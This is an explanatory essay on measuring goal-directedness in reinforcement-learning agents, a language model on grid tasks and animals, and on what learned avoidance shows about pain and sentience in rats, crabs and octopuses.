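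The same ambiguity can arise in avoidance. Suppose an agent comes to a fork where both branches lead to an exit. One branch has a red square a few steps along it, and the agent loses a point if it steps on the square. During training, the square is always on the left, and the agent learns to turn right every time. It might have learned to avoid the square, or only to turn right. To find out, we can switch off learning and put the square on the left in half of the test runs and on the right in the other half. An agent that only turns right will step on it in half of the runs.

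The most direct measure is how often the agent makes the best choice for a candidate goal. For the goal of avoiding the red square, the agent that always turns right makes the best choice in 100% of training runs and 50% of test runs. But this measure doesn't separate an agent's goals from its abilities. An agent that couldn't tell red from grey might also score 50%, even if it would avoid the red square when able to identify it.

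MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start instead from Dennett's idea that we can attribute a goal when doing so helps us predict behaviour. They suppose that the agent pursues a candidate goal with some degree of consistency and is otherwise as random as possible. They then find the degree that predicts its choices best and ask how much better this prediction is than chance. For a single choice among *n* options:

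goal-directedness = average log of the probability predicted for the action taken − log(1/*n*)

In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction gives that side a probability of 0.8. Using natural logs, the average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random gives log 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

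At the fork, the scores would be:

| Agent | Training: "avoid red" | Training: "go right" | Test: "avoid red" | Test: "go right" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always turns right | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always avoids the red square | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |

We can distinguish the two agents by their test scores but not by their training scores. The square needs to change sides during the test. If it were always on the right, the agent that always turns right would step on it every time and still score 0.69 for "avoid red", because the measure gives the same score for perfectly achieving a goal and perfectly defeating it. MacDermott and colleagues point this out and suggest a negative score for agents that do worse than chance.

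Neither measure can show whether an agent that avoids the red square expects to lose a point. The agent might have a direct link from seeing red on one side to turning the other way. A revaluation test could distinguish these cases, but it is awkward to run on a network that can no longer learn. The agent would need a working memory of how many points a red square now takes away, or a signal that indicates this. If it had met every combination of signal and colour in training, it could have learned a separate response to each one, so the test should include new combinations.

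### A language model on a grid

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) used behavioural tests and probes to study GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI. The model received a text map of a grid with walls and a goal square, and chose one step at a time. Unlike the Sokoban agent, it got its goal from written instructions.

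The model chose the best step less often on grids that were larger or had more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't simply favouring one direction. When it needed a key to open a door, it succeeded every time. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken steps were towards the key. When two paths were equally good and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key in 67% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Like Langosco's agents, it had learned an attraction that could compete with the goal its designers intended.

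Probes of the model's internal activity partly reconstructed the map. On 11-by-11 grids, a non-linear probe correctly identified what was in 75.7% of the squares, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The decoded positions of the agent and the goal were roughly right but blurred. After the model reasoned in words, the map was harder to decode, but the model's next step was easier to decode. A probe predicted that step correctly 41.5% of the time before the reasoning and 66.5% after it, compared with 25% by chance. Before the reasoning, it predicted all of the next five steps correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% by chance.

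Researchers can also use the decoded map to separate ability from goals. If the model's internal map puts the goal in the wrong place, a step that is wrong on the real grid may be right on that map. On average, 57.9% of the wrong steps were right on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many mistakes came from an imprecise map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

Some of these matches could be due to chance, however. In open space, two of the four possible steps are often equally good, so many of the model's mistakes would be good steps even on an unrelated map. In the densest mazes, where fewer steps are equally good, only 37.4% of the mistakes were good steps on the decoded map. The decoded map also predicted the model's steps slightly less well than the real map did. It may be the model's map or an imperfect reconstruction of that map.

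Changing the model's internal activity gave a weaker result than in Sokoban. When the researchers changed one layer at the points in the text where their probes had read the map, the model's choices stayed the same. The choices changed only when the researchers altered all the layers at once, either at the text of the grid or just before the answer. Altering every layer at the text of the grid is much like giving the model a different grid. The prompt included the goal's position, so it isn't surprising that a probe could find it. It is still unknown which internal state, if any, the model uses to choose a step based on that position.

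### Whether anyone can measure a goal objectively

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score reflects how well a researcher's formal model fits a system rather than a property of the system itself.

One reason for doubting claims about an agent's goals is that we can describe any goal more or less finely. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. Similarly, an agent that turns away from a red square at a fork might be avoiding that square, anything red, or the loss of a point. Each experiment rules out some descriptions and leaves others. But we can still find out whether the agent stores what each turn leads to without settling exactly what it counts as red.

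Another reason concerns agents that affect one another. If two mice compete for the cheese, the best choice for each depends on what the other will do, and the calculations soon become unmanageable. This seriously limits agents that work among people or other agents, but not a single agent at a fork.

Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that probes can find goals, because different networks could encode the same goal in different ways. To test this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to identify each network's task from its connection strengths. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that networks do not encode goals directly.

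This result shows less than it seems to, because the networks sorted data points into classes and weren't acting to bring anything about. The classifier's failure also doesn't mean there was nothing to find, since the tasks did differ and testing each network on both would probably have revealed the difference. Bush and colleagues, by contrast, read the activity of a single agent and then changed its behaviour by altering that activity. But Rajcic and Søgaard give a good reason not to expect a probe trained on one agent to work on another.

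Rajcic and Søgaard raise a harder problem, citing an experiment by Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues (2024) that found neurons in mice that tracked progress through a task. They take this to mean that a mouse can reach a goal without explicitly representing it. Something in the mouse presumably has to register what counts as finishing, but that information could be spread across the whole sequence of steps, and a search for a single goal signal would miss it.

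### The form of a goal and its meaning

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) draws a distinction that answers part of this objection. A goal's syntax is the form in which an agent represents it and combines it with other goals. Its semantics is its meaning, which in the paper's main example is a preference among policies. At the fork, a penalty of 1 for stepping on red and a penalty of 10 differ in form but have the same meaning, because both favour the same policies. Two networks could encode one goal in different ways, just as an active and a passive sentence can describe the same event.

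MacDermott and colleagues' measure concerns a goal's meaning, and its score doesn't change when the rewards are rescaled. Probes are used to find the form a goal takes inside a network. A second network may still have the same goal if a probe fails on it, and networks with the same score may work very differently inside.

David Abel and others proved in 2021 that some goals cannot be expressed as a reward that depends only on the agent's present situation and action. For example, suppose an agent passes two forks and its designer wants it to turn the same way at both, but doesn't mind which way. If the agent went left at the first fork, turning left at the second must earn more than turning right, and if it went right, turning left must earn less. The reward can't meet both conditions unless the agent's situation includes a record of its first turn.

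The reward shows at most what the designer wants. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, warn that a subject's preferences may differ from those the reward implies, as they do in the agent that always turns right. That agent also shows a problem with treating preferences among policies as enough for a goal. Its behaviour fits a preference for the right-hand branch, but it may contain only a link from the fork to turning right.

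Abel and Ho require more than preferences for an agent to represent goals. They hold that goal representations combine with knowledge about the world and with one another, and they give devaluation as a test of whether goals combine with knowledge. An avoidance experiment could test whether goals combine with one another. An agent could be trained to swerve right around a red square and, separately, left around a blue one, then be shown both squares side by side. Averaging the two swerves would take it straight into them, whereas an agent that combined its goals would look for a way around both. Avoiding both squares would rule out simple blending of responses, though the agent might still be adding up stored values.

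### Goals that come from training

Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that a system has goals if it learned to produce its outputs because of what they contribute to later reward, partly through their effects on the situations it faces next. An image classifier fails this test because its answer to one picture does not affect which picture comes next. A reinforcement learner that plays Atari games passes because it can learn to make a move that earns nothing immediately but leads to a position where it can score.

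By this standard, both agents at the fork have goals, because each learned from where its turns led a few steps later. They keep those goals after learning stops. Butlin says he isn't trying to capture the difference between goal-directed and habitual behaviour, so we can't use his account to determine whether either agent represents a goal.

Butlin also applies the account to a second network trained to copy the first by being shown the correct move in every situation. The copy might behave identically, get the same goal-directedness score, and even contain the same plan. Butlin would still deny that it has goals, because its training was never sensitive to what its moves led to. Training history explains how each network came to act as it does, and on theories like Shea's it helps determine what the network's internal states represent. But if the same internal change redirected both networks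 in the same way, it would be odd to say that an expected outcome guides only one of them.

Butlin also argued in 2022 that language models trained only to predict the next word are not agents, because their outputs don't affect their inputs during that training. Some newer models have had further training that might change this conclusion. Bush and colleagues mention DeepSeek-R1, which got its reasoning abilities mainly through reinforcement learning.

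*Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin, 2023) argues that reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency, and that those that search ahead with a model of their environment can act for reasons. The Sokoban agent is hard to classify because its designers gave it no model, but it seems to have learned to search. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues that model-free agents can have intent, even though people ordinarily associate intent with planning and a causal model of the world. An agent's training rule can't show that it doesn't plan, so anyone who wants to use a particular agent as an example of intent without planning would first have to examine its internal workings.

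## What learned avoidance shows about pain and feeling

An artificial agent can learn to avoid red squares that cost it points, and few people would conclude that red squares hurt it. It is much more tempting to conclude that a shock hurts a crab when the crab learns to avoid the place where it was shocked. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. When people learn to avoid something harmful, it is usually because it hurt them.
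2. The crab has learned to avoid something harmful too.
3. So it probably hurt the crab.

This argument infers a similar cause from a similar effect, so it is weaker if learned avoidance can have other causes, as the weakened connections in the fly and the isolated spinal cords of mice suggest.

*Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans* (Birch, Burn and colleagues, 2021) defines sentience as the capacity to have feelings and distinguishes it from nociception, a nervous system's detection of stimuli that do or could cause damage. In a 2023 article for the London School of Economics, one of the review's researchers warns that an animal may escape injury by reflex without feeling pain. A person who touches a hot stove, for example, pulls their hand away before they feel the burn.

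One reply is that the unpleasantness of pain makes us care about the injury and avoid similar things in future, as Moncoucy, Dołęga and colleagues (2025) argue in *The value of consciousness*. They cite pain asymbolia, a condition usually caused by brain damage, in which people can say where they are injured but don't mind, and don't protect themselves as others would. This is good evidence that the system that makes pain unpleasant also helps people avoid harm. But it doesn't show that all learned avoidance needs such a system, and Moncoucy and colleagues accept that other creatures could in principle have the same abilities without feeling.

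### Defence without felt fear

*The birth, death and resurrection of avoidance*, by Joseph LeDoux and colleagues, claims that the circuits behind freezing and avoidance work nonconsciously. LeDoux supports this claim with evidence from people. The fear they report doesn't reliably match their defensive responses. A threatening picture can cause bodily reactions in people who report no fear and can't consciously see it. Brain damage can disrupt these reactions without eliminating the feeling of fear, and drugs can affect one more than the other.

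If LeDoux is right, we can't infer that a rat feels afraid just because it crosses the box, even if it crosses to reach safety. The rat may still feel afraid, since other circuits could produce fear at the same time. His argument is also mainly about fear of the tone, and a rat that feels no fear of the tone might still feel pain when the shock comes.

Much of this evidence concerns automatic reactions, so applying it to learned actions requires a further inference. Birch and colleagues note that people seem to learn simple associations unconsciously, but consider learning from the consequences of one's actions more strongly linked to sentience. That link is also uncertain. In experiments on unconscious learning, people are usually unaware of a cue or its connection with the outcome, but they may still feel the outcome.

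### How a feeling could change a goal

Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine gave feeling a more specific role. An animal's body may need water, or may have become averse to a food, but what the animal knows about the results of its actions doesn't include this information. They proposed that the animal learns what an outcome is worth from how it feels when it experiences that outcome. *Interface Problems and the Role of Experience* quotes their description of this as "learning about one's own hedonic or affective reactions to the goal".

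Dickinson illustrated the idea with a story about himself. He once fell ill after eating watermelon, but later went looking for it again. He discovered that it now disgusted him only when he tasted it, and after that he no longer wanted it. The illness had changed his reaction to the taste, but his goal didn't change until he tasted the fruit again.

In 1991, Balleine and Dickinson reported a similar effect in rats that had pressed a lever for sugar water. Some rats became ill straight afterwards and developed an aversion to the sugar water, while others became ill too late to develop one. Some rats in each group then tasted the sugar water again, and the rest got plain water. When the rats could press the lever again but got nothing for it, illness reduced pressing only in the averse rats that had tasted the sugar water again. Like Dickinson and Dawson's thirsty rats, they needed to experience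 the outcome's new value before it could affect their behaviour.

The reaction to a taste and the memory of its value also seem to be partly separate in the brain. Balleine and Dickinson (2000), in *The Effect of Lesions of the Insular Cortex on Instrumental Conditioning*, damaged the taste region of the insular cortex in rats. The rats still learned to press levers and pull chains for food, but eating their fill of one food affected their choice of action less than it did in undamaged rats. This difference appeared only when the rats received no food during the test, which suggests that the region helps rats remember a food's value when the food is absent.

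These experiments are good evidence that rats learn the value of some goals by experiencing them, but they don't show that the experience is felt. We could write a program that stores a value of +1 for sugar water and has a separate taste reaction. Illness changes the reaction to −1, but the program updates the stored value only when it next tastes sugar water. Until then it would keep seeking sugar water, as Dickinson kept seeking watermelon, but we would have no reason to think it felt disgust.

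*Interface Problems and the Role of Experience* raises the objection that this way of keeping goals in line with bodily needs would be inefficient. Dickinson, for example, had to find another watermelon to learn that he didn't want it. But animals can have inefficient mechanisms, and the 1991 results suggest that rats have this one.

*Animal emotion* describes a proposal to define emotion as the process by which changes in a reward's value come to control learned actions. By that definition, the rats that stopped pressing had an emotion, but whether they felt it is an open question.

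### Disgusting food and dangerous food

We also can't tell from avoidance alone whether an animal dislikes what it avoids. Suppose two people try shrimp for the first time. One gets food poisoning and the other breaks out in hives. Both avoid shrimp afterwards, but only the first finds the taste disgusting. The second may still like the taste and avoid shrimp to prevent another reaction.

In 1983, Marcia Pelchat and colleagues looked for the same difference in rats by watching their mouths and faces. Rats lick and stick out their tongues at a taste they accept, but gape and shake their heads at a bitter one. When a taste was followed by nausea from lithium chloride, gut discomfort from lactose or a shock to the feet, the rats later drank less of it. But only the rats given lithium began to react to it as if it were bitter.

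The groups differed in more than the kind of harm, however. The lactose was both the taste and the cause of discomfort, and the rats chose how much of it to drink. Schier, Hyde and Spector (2019), in *Conditioned taste aversion versus avoidance*, therefore gave every rat the same sweet taste, saccharin, and then infused a substance directly into its gut. They later put a little saccharin into each rat's mouth and filmed its reactions for 30 seconds:

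| Infusion after saccharin | Avoidance of saccharin | Rejection movements |
|---|---|---|
| High dose of lithium | All rats, after one pairing | Large increase |
| One-fifth of that dose | After about three pairings | No significant increase |
| Lactose | After about four pairings, in all rats but one | No increase |
| One-tenth of the high dose | No consistent avoidance during training | No increase |
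| Salt water | None | No increase |

So rats can learn to avoid a taste without reacting to it as disgusting. It is less clear that they learn different things from nausea and gut discomfort. The one-fifth dose of lithium also produced avoidance without rejection, so lactose may just have been less harmful than the full dose. Only five rats received the one-fifth dose, so the researchers could have missed a small increase in rejection. However, Schier and colleagues point out that disrupting the insular cortex can weaken avoidance without weakening rejection, which is hard to explain if avoidance is just a milder form of disgust.

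It is also uncertain whether the lactose rats were avoiding danger, as the person with hives was. In a second experiment, rats had to lick a dry spout more and more times to earn each small drink of saccharin. Rats given the high dose of lithium gave up sooner than rats given salt water, but rats given lactose did not. Even the two lactose rats that had refused all saccharin in the drinking tests worked for it here. A rat that expected saccharin to cause discomfort should have been less willing to work for it, unless it had learned that a small drink was harmless.

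Rejection movements such as gaping don't show that a rat feels disgust. In 1978, Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren found that rats still gaped at bitter quinine after surgery had disconnected the brainstem from the rest of the brain, so gaping can be a reflex. Researchers can use these movements to separate two kinds of avoidance, but not to determine which kind involves feeling.

*Encoding of Aversion by Dopamine and the Nucleus Accumbens* notes that many researchers use avoidance as a stand-in for dislike because dislike is hard to measure. The rats show that this can be misleading. Inferring dislike from avoidance is even riskier in simpler animals, since *Evaluating the Presence of Disgust in Animals* suggests that in worms, flies and honey bees, chemical cues probably trigger avoidance directly through reflexive circuits.

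### Adding up signs of sentience

Birch and colleagues don't treat avoidance as proof of pain. The UK government had asked them whether welfare law should cover cephalopods, such as octopuses, and decapods, such as crabs. They used eight criteria. Four concern the nervous system:

- receptors for harmful stimuli
- brain regions that combine information from different senses
- connections between those receptors and regions
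- responses to harm that painkillers or the animal's own brain chemicals can change

The other four concern behaviour:

- weighing harm against reward
- protecting an injured part of the body
- learning associations with harm, or new ways to avoid it
- valuing painkillers when injured

On their scale, confidence that an animal meets at least three criteria counts as "substantial" evidence of sentience, at least five as "strong" and at least seven as "very strong". Octopuses met seven and true crabs five. The team recommended that UK welfare law treat all cephalopods and decapods as sentient.

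An animal can meet the learning criterion without having a goal. In 2013, Barry Magee and Robert Elwood reported an experiment in which shore crabs could enter either of two dark shelters in a brightly lit tank. Crabs that repeatedly got shocks in one shelter soon began to choose the other. But when the researchers changed the direction the crabs faced at the start, the crabs went to the shelter where they had been shocked. They had apparently learned which way to move rather than which shelter was dangerous. A stimulus-response link could produce this kind of learned avoidance.

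In her foreword to the review, the psychologist Nicola Clayton finds evidence of goal-directed action persuasive, but says that an animal could learn stimulus-response links without being sentient. The review's learning criterion accepts either kind of evidence. The review also rejects criteria that an animal without a central nervous system could meet and, according to its 2021 assessment, jellyfish did not convincingly meet any of the eight it uses. The box jellyfish that learned to avoid stripes now seem to meet the learning criterion. Meeting one criterion would still leave them in the lowest category, "sentience unknown or unlikely", but the result makes the learning criterion less useful as evidence of feeling.

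The evidence about painkillers is stronger. In a 2021 experiment by Robyn Crook, octopuses injected with acid came to prefer a chamber where they had received a local anaesthetic, but uninjured octopuses did not. Birch and colleagues report that the anaesthetic also stopped the continuing signals from the injured arm towards the brain. On Mowrer's theory, relief could strengthen a response without the animal representing any goal, or perhaps even feeling anything. But a withdrawal reflex can't explain why an injured octopus would return to a place where the signals from its injury had stopped.

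Combining several kinds of evidence is sensible, because anyone who denies that an animal feels pain then has to explain each kind in another way. Counting criteria is a rougher method, since an animal could reach "substantial" evidence on anatomy alone. Clayton also asks whether some criteria, such as the two that involve painkillers, tend to go together. If they do, counting both would exaggerate the evidence. Birch and colleagues call their scale a rule of thumb and accept that some criteria matter more than others.

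A later review that updates their work, *Sentience in cephalopod molluscs*, raises squid from four criteria to five but leaves nautiluses at one. *Sentience in decapod crustaceans* applies the same framework and again credits true crabs with five. The cephalopod review did not conclude with confidence that any animal failed any criterion. Low scores came from a lack of research, so squid score higher partly because they have been studied more.

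### From goals to feelings, and back

If Dickinson and Balleine are right, a represented goal is evidence of feeling, at least when an animal has to experience an outcome before it changes how much it wants that outcome. If feeling gives goals their value in people, and rats revalue goals in much the same way, then feeling may also give goals their value in rats, whose brains are fairly similar to ours. The argument is much weaker for an octopus, and weaker still for the Sokoban agent, which seems to plan but had nothing like hunger or injury in its training.

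Anselme and Robinson (2015) hold in *“Wanting,” “Liking,” and Their Relation to Consciousness* that the basic processes behind wanting and liking work unconsciously, which challenges the argument even for people and rats. If they are right, an animal could pursue a goal, and even react to it with pleasure in some sense, without conscious feeling.

The absence of a goal is weaker evidence against feeling. A person who checks the stove out of habit would still feel a burn, and the male rats whose crossing had become habitual presumably felt shocks much as they had before. Finding that one response is a habit is therefore almost no evidence about whether an animal feels pain. Finding that none of an animal's behaviour depended on the value of an outcome would be stronger evidence against feeling. That animal couldn't use feelings to set the value of its goals, so we would lose one reason to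 think it had feelings. But it might still have feelings that served some other function, or none.

### Whether goals matter without feeling

Birch and colleagues hold that a sentient being has interests, which we must consider in how we treat it. Moncoucy and colleagues say that a simple reinforcement learner may have the goal of maximising reward, but that reward has no value for the learner beyond the responses the reward triggers. If only feelings matter morally, experiments on goals matter to how we should treat an animal only so far as they help us find out what it feels.

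Some philosophers think feeling is less important. François Kammerer argued in 2022 that if the mind is entirely physical, conscious feeling probably has no special moral significance. On some theories of welfare, a creature fares well to the extent that it gets what it wants. If wanting requires only a represented goal, a creature that acts to reach safety could have an interest in getting there without feeling anything. Critics can object that failing to get there can't be bad for a creature that feels nothing. Defenders can reply that people want things they will never experience, such as for their children to do well after they die. But those people have feelings, so the example doesn't show that wanting would matter without feeling.
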